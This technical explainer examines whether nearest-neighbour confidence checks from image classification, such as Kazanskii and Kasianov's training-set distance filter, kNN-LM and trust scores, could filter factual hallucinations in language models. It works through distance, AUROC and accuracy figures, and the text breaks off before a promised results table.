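# Checking language model outputs against similar training text: could nearest-neighbour confidence checks from image classification filter hallucinations?

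## What is the proposal?

A neighbourhood check helps decide whether to trust a particular output of a machine-learning model by comparing the new case with the examples the model learned from. If enough of those examples are close to it, the check accepts the output, and otherwise it rejects it. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, tried such a check on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. They suggested that it might also work for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which sometimes state falsehoods fluently. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of that idea over a language model's whole training text.

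### Embeddings and distance

Embeddings define what "close" means for two pictures or two sentences, which is otherwise not obvious. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a piece of text. The model that produces the list, called the encoder, has learned to give similar items similar lists. It can be a different model from the one being tested. The encoders that Kazanskii and Kasianov used produce lists of 384 to 1,000 numbers, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic.

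Suppose an encoder turns three sentences into these embeddings:

- A, "The cat slept on the sofa": (4, 3)
- B, "A kitten dozed on the couch": (3, 4)
- C, "The bank raised its interest rate": (−3, 4)

Each pair of numbers describes an arrow drawn from the origin of a graph, and the angle between two arrows measures how much the sentences differ. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of that angle:

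$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

All three arrows have length 5. The cosine for A and B is (4×3 + 3×4)/25 = 0.96, so the distance is 0.04. The cosine for A and C is (−12 + 12)/25 = 0, so the distance is 1. The distance depends only on direction, so an arrow to (8, 6) is at distance 0 from A even though it is twice as long.

Suppose A is the new item and B and C are the stored examples, with B as A's nearest neighbour. The check has two settings, a distance limit L and the number of neighbours N that must lie within it. With L = 0.1, A passes if N = 1, because B is within the limit, but fails if N = 2, because C is far outside it. A real collection holds millions of embeddings or more, so engineers keep them in a vector index, a data structure that finds the nearest ones without measuring the distance to every entry.

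### What a filter buys

A check of this kind withholds some outputs rather than correcting them. The hope is that most of these are bad, but some good ones will be withheld too.

For example, ten answers, seven right and three wrong, might be ordered like this from the farthest from the training examples to the nearest: wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, right. Without a filter, accuracy is 70%. If the filter rejects the three farthest answers, its acceptance rate (the share of outputs it lets through) is 70%, and six of the seven remaining answers are right, or 86%. To remove the last wrong answer, the filter has to reject the six farthest, three of which are right. Accuracy is then 100%, but only four answers are left. If distance were unrelated to correctness, accuracy would stay around 70% however many answers the filter rejected. The accuracy of a filtered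 model is therefore hard to interpret without its acceptance rate.

Researchers often want a single number for the whole ranking instead of one per limit, and they usually use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. The ten answers above give 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The first wrong answer lies farther out than all seven right ones, the second farther than six, and the third farther than four, so the score orders 17 of the 21 pairs correctly and AUROC is 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. AUROC doesn't show where to set the limit or reflect how rare wrong answers are.

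### Two things called hallucination

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and uses it to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining on a body of text, the training corpus, shaped the numbers inside the model that produce these probabilities, but the model does not consult the corpus while it writes. The probabilities describe which token is likely to come next, not whether the text is true, and a false sentence can be a very likely continuation.

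The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent, grammatical output that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. The survey separates these two failures using a division from earlier work by Huang and colleagues.

A factuality hallucination is a false or invented statement about the world, such as that Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia or that Sarah Collins was the first person to travel to Mars, in 2022. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied. In one of the survey's examples, the user provides a sentence about plastic pollution harming marine life, asks what the harms are, and gets an answer about recycling in cities. Such an answer may still be true. Alansari and Luqman describe an output that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the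 manuscript in 1797. If the source text doesn't give the date, the addition counts as a hallucination even if the date is right.

Searching the training corpus could at best help detect the first kind of failure. Whether a summary is faithful to a contract depends on the contract, which the corpus probably does not contain. A sound summary of an unusual private document might well be far from everything in the corpus, and a distance check would then wrongly reject it.

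### How often current models guess

Models still produce many factuality hallucinations, though the rate varies widely between models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures them with a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55% (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

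These percentages are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, gives the formula:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate excludes correct answers. Astra's rate of 59% means that when it doesn't have the correct answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of answering "I don't know". It does not mean that 59% of all Astra's answers are false, and only Claude Fable 5.2 gets more of the questions right.

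A filter would have to catch the wrong answers, and for some models the published figures are enough to calculate their share of all questions. Carbon answers 58% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Argon answers 48% correctly and about 2% incorrectly. For Opus 5.5, the firm reports a net score of 48, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Together with the 50% rate, that implies roughly 65% correct and 17% incorrect.

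| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in October 2026, removing those that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and revising faulty ones, so comparisons over time need some care. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 15% on the older set, so Argon's 4% rate is partly due to the new questions. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, barely changed, from 51% to 50%. When the test first appeared in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found rates of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5, which each answered 39% of the questions correctly.

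Argon has a low hallucination rate because it often declines to answer when it doesn't have the correct answer. It has fewer correct answers to give than Carbon, but it declines more often when it lacks one. A neighbourhood check would do something similar from outside the model, replacing doubtful answers with no answer. It would have many wrong answers to remove from Opus 5.5's output, but very few from Argon's. A filter that discarded just 5% of Argon's correct answers would lose more correct answers than there are wrong ones to catch.

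### The check, restated for text

For a language model, the check would first split the training corpus into windows (stretches of consecutive tokens), turn each window into an embedding, and store the embeddings in a vector index. When the model produces an answer, the check would embed it in the same way and count the stored windows within distance L of it. If there are fewer than N, the check would flag the answer as a possible hallucination; otherwise it would let the answer through. Kazanskii and Kasianov chose L and N for images by trying many values on a set of pictures with known labels. For text, the values could be chosen in the same way on a set of answers that people had already marked as right or wrong.

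The proposal rests on the intuition that models make mistakes where they had little relevant training text. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) lend this some support in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, where they list weaknesses in the training data among the causes of hallucination, on the grounds that models absorb statistical correlations and not grounded facts. But they attribute other hallucinations to the training process, and others to generation, when an ambiguous prompt or the random choice of a token can cause an error. Distance from the training text has no obvious connection with mistakes about a thoroughly documented subject.

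Alansari and Luqman sort existing hallucination detectors into five families, according to whether they rely on retrieved documents, the model's own uncertainty, embeddings, a trained classifier, or agreement among repeated answers. The neighbourhood check would belong to two of these families, since it retrieves text but judges by embedding distance alone, and it may well have the weaknesses of both. According to the survey, retrieval-based detectors are extremely sensitive to the quality of the text they search, and embedding-based ones can get worse on unfamiliar subjects and in languages with little written material.

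Kazanskii and Kasianov suggested applying their check to language, but they tested it only on images, where it raised accuracy on the images it accepted. The first version of their paper, from September 2025, presented this filtering as groundwork for algorithms that detect hallucinations, and its conclusion recommended the method for language processing, "where hallucinations are common". The January 2026 revision dropped that framing. Its abstract calls the approach "potentially generalizable beyond computer vision", and its discussion still names language as the most likely extension, but its conclusion doesn't mention hallucinations. The code repository is still named "prior_hallucinations".

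Both versions describe two obstacles. One is deciding how to divide the text. An image is a separate object with one embedding, but a corpus is a continuous run of tokens, so somebody has to choose the window length and the stride, which is the number of tokens from the start of one window to the start of the next. Kazanskii and Kasianov wondered whether using several window lengths together might work better than using one. They would have preferred a stride of one token, and did not know how much a longer stride would lose.

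The other obstacle is the size of the index. Indexing ImageNet, the image collection they used, took about a million embeddings, while indexing the training text of GPT-3, a model from 2020, at a one-token stride would take about 499 billion. In the revision, they call storage on that scale infeasible "without substantial compression or aggregation".

They did not explicitly raise the question that comes before both of these, which is whether an output's distance from the training text indicates anything about whether it is true. If it does not, no choice of window will make the check work, and the resources needed for the index hardly matter.

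## How does the check work on images, and how well?

In image classification, an image's distance from the training data is somewhat related to whether its label is correct. Kazanskii and Kasianov tested six classifiers, and on average each was more accurate when the check withheld its labels for images far from the training data. The value of this gain depends on how it is measured and on what a filter that uses less compute would have achieved.

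### The procedure

All six classifiers were trained on the ImageNet-1K training set, about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories. They ranged in size from ShuffleNet-V2, with 2.3 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to DeiT-Base, with 86.4 million. Because Kazanskii and Kasianov knew which pictures were in the training set, they could index all of them. For each new picture, they retrieved the 1,000 nearest training pictures, while the classifier separately assigned a label. The check accepted the label if at least N of those neighbours lay within distance L.

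Suppose N is 3 and the four nearest training pictures are at distances 0.12, 0.21, 0.28 and 0.35. If the limit L is 0.30, three neighbours are within it and the label passes. If L is 0.25, only two are, so the label fails. For a fixed N, the rule just compares the distance to the Nth nearest neighbour (here 0.28) with L.

Kazanskii and Kasianov chose N using three quarters of ImageNet-V2, a newer set of pictures in the same categories, and kept the remaining quarter for testing. For each candidate N, they tried 241 values of L. Each value gives an acceptance rate and an accuracy, and these points form a curve. They kept the N with the best curve overall but left L free because it determines how strict the filter is, so their results describe a range of filters rather than one recommended setting.

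They then tested the check on the remaining quarter of ImageNet-V2 and on 10,121 pictures from ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. ObjectNet is much harder for DeiT-Base, which labels 26.9% of its pictures correctly, compared with 69.6% of the ImageNet-V2 test pictures. Kazanskii and Kasianov also divided each test set into three groups of categories to see how much the results varied.

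### What the gain amounts to

Kazanskii and Kasianov summarise each curve with a figure they call Normalized Confidence Gain (NCG). It compares the unfiltered accuracy, $A_0$, with $\bar{A}$, the accuracy of the accepted labels averaged over acceptance rates from 0.1 to 1:

$$\text{NCG} = \frac{\bar{A} - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The NCG calculation leaves out acceptance rates below 0.1, where the curve is erratic. Near full acceptance there are few points, so the curve is extended in a straight line. An NCG of 0 means the filter brings no improvement on average.

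NCG can be converted into accuracy. DeiT-Base is 69.6% accurate on ImageNet-V2 when every picture is accepted. With the best encoder, its NCG is 0.449, so its average accuracy with the filter is 0.696 + 0.449 × 0.304, or about 83%. This average covers filters ranging from very lenient ones to ones that reject nine pictures in ten, and lenient filters raise accuracy less. If accuracy rose in a straight line as the filter became stricter, it would be about 76% with 80% of the pictures accepted and 97% with 10% accepted, though the real curve need not be straight.

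On ObjectNet, DeiT-Base's NCG is only 0.214, although its average accuracy rises by 15.6 percentage points, from 26.9% to 42.5%, compared with a gain of 13.6 points on ImageNet-V2. NCG is lower on ObjectNet because it divides the gain by the distance from the starting accuracy to 100%, which is much larger there. Kazanskii and Kasianov remark that the absolute improvements are smaller on ObjectNet, but that is wrong for this classifier if "absolute" means percentage points of accuracy.

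Even a perfect filter, which would reject every wrong label before any right one, could not reach an NCG of 1. Once the acceptance rate $x$ exceeds the share of right labels, the filter must accept some wrong ones, and its accuracy falls to $A_0/x$. Averaged over the same range as before, the NCG of a perfect filter for DeiT-Base would be 0.81 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.43 on ObjectNet. The last column of the table compares the check with a perfect filter for the three DeiT classifiers, which differ mainly in size.

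| Classifier and test set | Unfiltered accuracy | NCG | Average accuracy with filter | Gain in points | Share of a perfect filter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, ImageNet-V2 | 69.6% | 0.449 | 83.2% | 13.6 | 55% |
| DeiT-Small, ImageNet-V2 | 66.6% | 0.431 | 81.0% | 14.4 | 55% |
| DeiT-Tiny, ImageNet-V2 | 58.2% | 0.408 | 75.3% | 17.1 | 56% |
| DeiT-Base, ObjectNet | 26.9% | 0.214 | 42.5% | 15.6 | 50% |
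| DeiT-Small, ObjectNet | 22.9% | 0.188 | 37.4% | 14.5 | 50% |
| DeiT-Tiny, ObjectNet | 15.2% | 0.119 | 25.3% | 10.1 | 45% |

The remark about smaller gains is true of DeiT-Tiny but not of the other two models. Relative to what was possible, the check did only slightly worse on ObjectNet, a smaller drop than in the raw NCG values.

The ObjectNet figures are very uncertain, though. For DeiT-Base, the mean across the three groups of categories is 0.214, with a standard deviation of 0.153. In accuracy, that is a gain of 15.6 points, plus or minus about 11, so the check may hardly help for some categories. On ImageNet-V2, the corresponding spread is only about 2 points. Three groups are too few to tell which test set has the larger gain.

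Even a successful filter can let many errors through. For DeiT-Base on ObjectNet, more than half of the labels that the check accepts are wrong, on average over the range of filters.

### The choice of encoder

The encoder makes a large difference. With DeiT-Base as the classifier, Kazanskii and Kasianov obtained these NCG values:

| Encoder | Numbers per embedding | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
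| MobileNet-V2 | 1,000 | 0.194 | 0.044 |
| DINO-V1 ViT-S/16 | 384 | 0.357 | 0.059 |
| DINO-V1 ViT-B/16 | 768 | 0.390 | 0.079 |
| DINO-V1 ViT-B/8 | 768 | 0.414 | 0.132 |
| DINO-V2 ViT-S/14 | 384 | 0.404 | 0.189 |
| DINO-V2 ViT-B/14 | 768 | 0.449 | 0.214 |

Kazanskii and Kasianov attribute the better results to "more sophisticated" encoders, meaning longer embeddings, higher image resolution and a richer training set. Length alone doesn't explain the results, because MobileNet-V2 has the longest embeddings and performs worst. The training data looks more important. The DINO-V1 encoders learned from ImageNet itself, without its labels, while the DINO-V2 encoders learned from a curated set of 142 million pictures. On ObjectNet, the small DINO-V2 encoder beats every DINO-V1 encoder, including two whose embeddings are twice as long. The two generations also differ in other ways, so this comparison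 only suggests that the training data matters more.

The best N also depended on the encoder. For MobileNet-V2 and all three DINO-V1 encoders it was 1, so the check used only the nearest picture. For the larger DINO-V2 encoder it ranged from 7 to 60, depending on the classifier. Anyone who changes the encoder would have to tune the check again.

Using several encoders together did not help. Kazanskii and Kasianov let the best encoder accept its share of the pictures first, then let the others accept some of the rest. For DeiT-Base, this lowered NCG from 0.449 to 0.361 on ImageNet-V2 and from 0.214 to 0.141 on ObjectNet. They had nevertheless promised "further accuracy improvements" from combining embeddings in the abstract of the first version. The method probably failed because only one encoder had to accept a picture, so the weaker ones could readmit pictures that the best one had rejected.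 Requiring all the encoders to agree might work better, but they report no test of this.

### Telling datasets apart

The January 2026 revision adds a comparison with three established scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs. For this comparison, Kazanskii and Kasianov scored every picture by its average distance to its N nearest neighbours instead of using the yes-or-no rule.

The three rival methods use the classifier's internals. A classifier computes a raw score for each category, and the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The highest probability is the softmax confidence. Energy combines the raw scores into a single number without converting them to probabilities. ODIN computes the softmax confidence after rescaling the raw scores and, optionally, altering the picture slightly. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's internal representation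 is from the average for the training pictures, allowing for how widely their representations spread in each direction.

The AUROC values below use the classifier ResNet-101 for the three rivals and the larger DINO-V2 encoder for neighbour distance.

| Score | ImageNet-V2 against ImageNet | ObjectNet against ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 0.587 | 0.851 |
| Energy | 0.592 | 0.900 |
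| ODIN | 0.623 | 0.889 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.568 | 0.895 |

When DeiT-Tiny replaces ResNet-101, Energy falls to 0.798 on ObjectNet and Mahalanobis distance to 0.724, both below neighbour distance. Kazanskii and Kasianov caution that the scores come from different underlying models, so the ranking does not isolate the merits of each method. For ResNet-101, tuning switched off both of ODIN's refinements, leaving plain softmax confidence, which every such classifier already produces. This gave the best result on ImageNet-V2, 0.623.

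The larger problem is that this comparison doesn't measure whether the model's answers are right. It counts every picture from ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet as "bad" and every picture from ImageNet as "good", so a perfect score would mean flagging every ImageNet-V2 picture, including the roughly 70% that DeiT-Base labels correctly. Since ImageNet-V2 contains the same kinds of picture as ImageNet, a score close to 0.5 may even be a sensible result. The 0.851 on ObjectNet shows that neighbour distance can detect unusual pictures, but not that it can detect mistakes.

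Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, explain why a score can be good at detecting unfamiliar input but poor at detecting mistakes. Many mistakes involve familiar pictures near the border between two categories, whereas detectors of unfamiliar input look for pictures unlike anything in the training data. Dong and colleagues measured how well several scores separate right labels from wrong ones on ImageNet-V2, using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.646 for Energy, the best score on ObjectNet in the table above.

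Those measurements also allow a rough comparison between neighbour distance and softmax confidence as filters. Kazanskii and Kasianov's accuracy figures compare the encoders only with one another and with no filter. CLIP mislabels 38.8% of the ImageNet-V2 pictures. When softmax confidence decides which labels to accept, the average error rate over all acceptance rates is 18.0%. That gives an NCG of at least 0.48, even if every accepted label in the range that Kazanskii and Kasianov leave out was right. Their best results on ImageNet-V2 range from 0.379 to 0.449 across the six classifiers. The classifiers differ, so this doesn't prove that softmax confidence would have worked better than neighbour distance, but it gives no reason to expect the reverse.

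### Distance without the label

The neighbourhood check's score depends only on the new picture and the stored pictures, not on the model's prediction, and tuning N or L can't change this. If DeiT-Base calls a picture a wolf and ShuffleNet-V2 calls the same picture a husky, a check with the same settings accepts both labels or rejects both, although at most one is right. The score estimates how hard the picture is likely to be for a model with that training set. This is useful because models make more mistakes on hard pictures, but the check can't identify a mistake on a picture that resembles many training examples.

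ImageNet's training pictures all have labels, but the check doesn't use them. If the ten nearest neighbours of the supposed wolf were all very close and all huskies, their closeness would count towards trusting the label "wolf", even though ten close huskies are strong evidence against it.

Other researchers had already used these labels. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compared a new picture with the training pictures at every layer of the classifier, meaning each successive stage of its computation. At each layer they retrieved the 75 nearest training pictures and counted how many had a label other than the one under consideration:

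$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\text{layers}} \#\{\text{neighbours of } x \text{ whose label is not } j\}$$

A high count means that the training data gives little support for label $j$. To judge how high a count is, Papernot and McDaniel compared it with the counts for the true labels of several hundred held-out pictures. For example, a network with four layers would give 300 neighbours in all. If 30 of them disagreed with a label, and 600 of 750 held-out pictures had at least 30 neighbours that disagreed with their true labels, the label would score 600/750, or 0.8. The method predicts the label with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility.

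The check lowered confidence sharply on pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on. When a network trained on handwritten digits was shown letters from A to J, its average softmax confidence was 33%, while the average credibility was 6%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 31% and 9%. The advantage was less obvious on ordinary test pictures. Softmax confidence appeared to match actual accuracy more closely than credibility did, although Papernot and McDaniel note that it was above 80% for almost every picture.

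Label agreement also exposed mislabelled test pictures that distance could not have found, because their neighbours were close. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test pictures where the method gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. In several, the official label was wrong. For example, the dataset listed a handwritten 4 as a 9.

In the same year, Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, the trust score, in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. It is the distance from the image to the nearest training example of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. If the nearest husky is at distance 0.15 and the nearest example of any other class is a wolf at 0.30, the label "husky" has a trust score of 2 and the label "wolf" a score of 0.5. The full method first discards outliers from each class, so that one odd or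 mislabelled example can't determine the score.

The trust score beat the classifiers' own confidence on five small benchmark datasets, with three kinds of classifier. On images, Jiang and colleagues concluded that it may offer little or no improvement for handwritten digits, house numbers and the ten-category collection CIFAR-10, and they called the outcome on the hundred-category CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". They also found that the score's advantage shrank as a classifier became more accurate. Their theory shows that a low trust score signals disagreement with the best possible classifier, but even that classifier can be wrong about ambiguous cases.

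So labels make the comparison more relevant, but they don't guarantee that it beats softmax confidence. The quality of the embedding also matters. An earlier paper, *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (2017), measured the density of points around a prediction in the network's own embedding space, and this beat traditional confidence scores in every task it covered. However, the method relied on special ways of training the network to get suitable embeddings, which isn't possible when checking somebody else's finished model.

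### Retrieval-based rejection in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods get better results by comparing the new case with stored examples of the predicted category and combining this with other evidence. Dong and colleagues' TrustVLM averages the embeddings of 16 labelled pictures from each category into one prototype. After CLIP chooses a label, TrustVLM adds the cosine similarity between the new picture and that label's prototype to CLIP's softmax confidence. If CLIP labels a picture of a dog as a seaplane, the picture will probably be unlike the seaplane prototype, so the total will be low.

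Across ten datasets of fairly specialised images, such as flowers, aircraft and satellite photos, the check raised the average AUROC for separating right labels from wrong ones from 0.822 to 0.870. AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.951 on flowers but barely changed on cars or pets. On ImageNet-V2, it rose from 0.797 to 0.813.

Dong and colleagues also tested the two parts of the score separately. Softmax confidence alone had an average AUROC of 0.822. Similarity to the prototype alone had 0.772, even though it takes the predicted label into account, which plain neighbour distance does not. But with the limit set to accept 95% of the right labels, similarity alone let through 62% of the wrong ones, compared with 70% for softmax confidence. Together they let through only 54%, so they evidently catch different mistakes. An image check of this kind seems more useful alongside the model's confidence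 than in place of it.

The advantage also depends on having stored pictures that resemble the new ones. For the main tests on ImageNet-V2 and other ImageNet variants, Dong and colleagues built the prototypes from pictures in each variant. When they used only ImageNet's own training pictures, the average improvement in AUROC over softmax confidence fell from 2.1 points to 1.1. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, there was no improvement.

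In *Prototype-Based Selective Prediction for Multimodal Instruction Models*, Soares, Vital Brazil and colleagues likewise use the distance to prototypes, together with the margin between competing prototypes. They report that this method consistently beat softmax confidence on CLINC150, a collection of short written requests, and on MedVQA, a set of questions about medical images.

All of these methods need a fixed list of categories. Captions have no such list, and two very different sentences may both describe a picture correctly. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for captions called MA-PAPSP. It retrieves the stored pictures nearest to the new one and averages the embeddings of their captions, giving closer matches more weight. This average is an estimate of a correct caption's embedding. MA-PAPSP then measures how similar the model's caption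 is to the estimate, and whether it fits better than slightly altered versions, such as one that says a girl is walking a cat instead of a dog. If the score is too low, MA-PAPSP withholds the caption.

On MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, the comparison with retrieved captions lowered the average share of poor captions among the accepted ones from 13.6% to 10.9%. A caption counted as poor or acceptable according to its similarity to a reference caption, so these figures measure resemblance to a good description more than truth. The check used 15 neighbours to reach 10.9%; with only one, the share was 15.3%, worse than without retrieval.

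The step that compares altered captions deals with a problem that a single limit L would also have, which is that the same similarity may be reassuring for one subject and a warning sign for another. Sarkar and colleagues measured the similarity between pictures of human actions and the names of those actions, and found that it varied much more for some actions than for others, even when the name was right. The neighbourhood check compares pictures with other pictures instead of words, but it also applies one limit to every subject.

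TrustVLM needs a few labelled pictures per category, and MA-PAPSP needs a separate collection of captioned pictures, which its user can choose to suit the task. Neither searches the data that the model learned from, so their results support comparing a prediction with relevant, trusted examples much more than they support measuring the distance to everything in a training set.

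## What would take the place of the image and its label in text?

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, but a chatbot's answer is not chosen from a list and may contain a dozen statements, some true and some false. Anyone adapting the neighbourhood check to text has to decide which piece of text to look up and which embeddings to use. The next token is the closest thing text has to a label, and a type of language model from 2019 already uses it that way.

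### Which text to look up

Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of Saudi Arabia?" and the model answers "Jeddah" instead of "Riyadh". A check that looked up only the prompt would flag unfamiliar questions before the model had written anything, but it would give "Riyadh" and "Jeddah" the same score because it ignores the answer. Kazanskii and Kasianov's image check has the same limitation because it ignores the classifier's label.

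Looking up the answer alone has the opposite problem. "Jeddah" occurs often in any large corpus, so plenty of training text would lie close to it whatever the question was. Joining the prompt to the answer fixes this and gives the two answers different embeddings. The difference may be small, though, because the two texts differ by only one word. The longer the prompt, the less the answer is likely to affect the embedding.

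Another option is to have a second program split the answer into separate statements, such as "Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia", and look up each one. A paragraph with nine true statements and one false would then get ten scores, so the filter could remove the statement with the worst score and keep the rest. The splitting program can make mistakes, and the true and false versions of a statement still differ by only a word or two.

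The finest division is a separate lookup at every token position. The query represents all the text up to that point, and the check looks up which tokens followed similar passages in the training text. This compares "Jeddah" directly with "Riyadh". It requires a search for every token of the answer and an index entry for every token of the corpus, including many commas and words like "the" that carry no factual content.

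### Which embeddings to use

A separate encoder needs only the text, so it works with models whose internals are secret, and one index can serve many models. Kazanskii and Kasianov took this approach with images. The alternative, using the language model's own hidden states, requires access to the model's internals and a new index for each model, but it shows which passages the model represents in similar ways.

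Hidden states contain some information about whether an answer is right. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) scores each answer by the position of its hidden state along a direction calibrated to separate right answers from wrong ones. For a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, this score had an AUROC of 0.693 on 1,999 question-and-answer pairs from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model assigned to the answer. Plain distance to the training text has no such calibration, so it might well do worse.

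There is also evidence that some errors leave little trace in the hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on what the model has learned about a subject from those that don't, and reports that detectors did substantially worse on the first type. "Jeddah" is probably an error of this type, because it is a large Saudi city that often appears in text about the country. If the hidden states for such errors lie among those for true statements, the errors will have much the same neighbours as the true statements.

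### The next token as a label

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM), which adds a searchable memory, called a datastore, to a trained language model. To build the datastore, they ran the model once over a collection of text and, at every position, stored its hidden state together with the token that came next. The hidden state describes the passage so far, and the next token acts as its label.

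The method relies on similar passages having similar continuations. As Khandelwal and colleagues point out, English speakers know that the same words can follow "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of", even if they don't know what those words are.

To predict the next token after a new passage $x$, the system retrieves the stored hidden states nearest to the current one (1,024 of them in the main experiments). It then converts their distances into a probability for each possible token $y$:

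$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, v_i = y} e^{-d_i}}{\sum_{i} e^{-d_i}}$$

Here $i$ runs over the retrieved neighbours, $v_i$ is the token stored with neighbour $i$, and $d_i$ is its distance from the new passage. Khandelwal and colleagues used squared straight-line distance instead of cosine distance. Tokens that none of the neighbours has get a probability of 0. The system then mixes the result with the ordinary model's prediction:

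$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Saudi Arabia is", and the search returns four neighbours. To keep the arithmetic simple, each city name counts as one token.

| Stored passage | Next token | $d$ | $e^{-d}$ | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…flew to the Saudi capital," | Riyadh | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.455 |
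| "…the seat of the Saudi government is" | Riyadh | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.276 |
| "…Saudi Arabia's main port is" | Jeddah | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.167 |
| "…the capital of Yemen is" | Sanaa | 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.102 |

The two shares for Riyadh add up to a probability of 0.731, while Jeddah gets 0.167. If the ordinary model had given Jeddah 0.5 and Riyadh 0.4, a mixture with λ = 0.25 would put Riyadh ahead, at 0.483 to 0.417.

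One of Khandelwal and colleagues' real examples works similarly. A Wikipedia article describes a singer who made her debut as "Micaela in Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The ordinary model gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167, but the neighbours gave it 0.624. The most heavily weighted neighbour was a sentence about Mahler bringing new operas to a theatre, "including Bizet's", and its next word was also "Carmen".

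Researchers use perplexity to measure how well a model predicts a whole text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. On Wikipedia articles kept out of training, the datastore lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though it contained only text the model had already trained on. This is encouraging for the neighbourhood check because it means nearby training text contains useful information that the model hasn't fully learned.

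The gain Khandelwal and colleagues found depended heavily on which hidden state they stored. On a separate set of validation articles, perplexity fell from 17.96 to 16.06 when they stored a vector from partway through the model's last layer, but only to 17.07 when they stored the model's final output. They suggest that the last step of the layer is used mainly to predict the next word, while the steps before it do more to represent the passage.

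### Agreement as a confidence score

A filter could use the same numbers to judge a token the model has already written. In the example, "Jeddah" would score 0.167 and "Riyadh" would have scored 0.731. A simpler score is the share of neighbours with the same next token, which is one in four for "Jeddah" and two in four for "Riyadh".

The two scores are closely related. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) divides every distance by a number called the temperature before applying the formula. The higher the temperature, the less the distances matter, and at very high temperatures the probability approaches the plain share of agreeing neighbours. At a temperature of 10, the example gives 0.24 for "Jeddah" and 0.52 for "Riyadh". The same study found that rare tokens mostly don't appear among the neighbours, so a correct but rare name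 could score 0.

A less obvious flaw is that agreement does not depend on how far away the neighbours are as a group. If every distance in the table were larger by 5, each weight would shrink by the same factor, the factor would cancel, and "Riyadh" would still score 0.731. A passage unlike anything in the corpus could get a perfect score if its remote neighbours happened to agree. A filter that relied only on agreement would therefore discard this overall distance, which is what the neighbourhood check measures.

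*Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) describes a method that adjusts a text classifier's confidence using similar training examples. The method retrieves the 32 nearest examples and multiplies the classifier's raw scores by a weight. One part of the weight grows as the neighbours get closer, and the other grows with the share of neighbours whose label matches the prediction. A low weight brings the probabilities closer together, which reduces confidence without changing the predicted label.

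They tested it on several tasks, including classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The table compares ordinary softmax confidence with the method, with and without label agreement. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Excess error measures how far a filter falls short of a perfect one across all acceptance rates.

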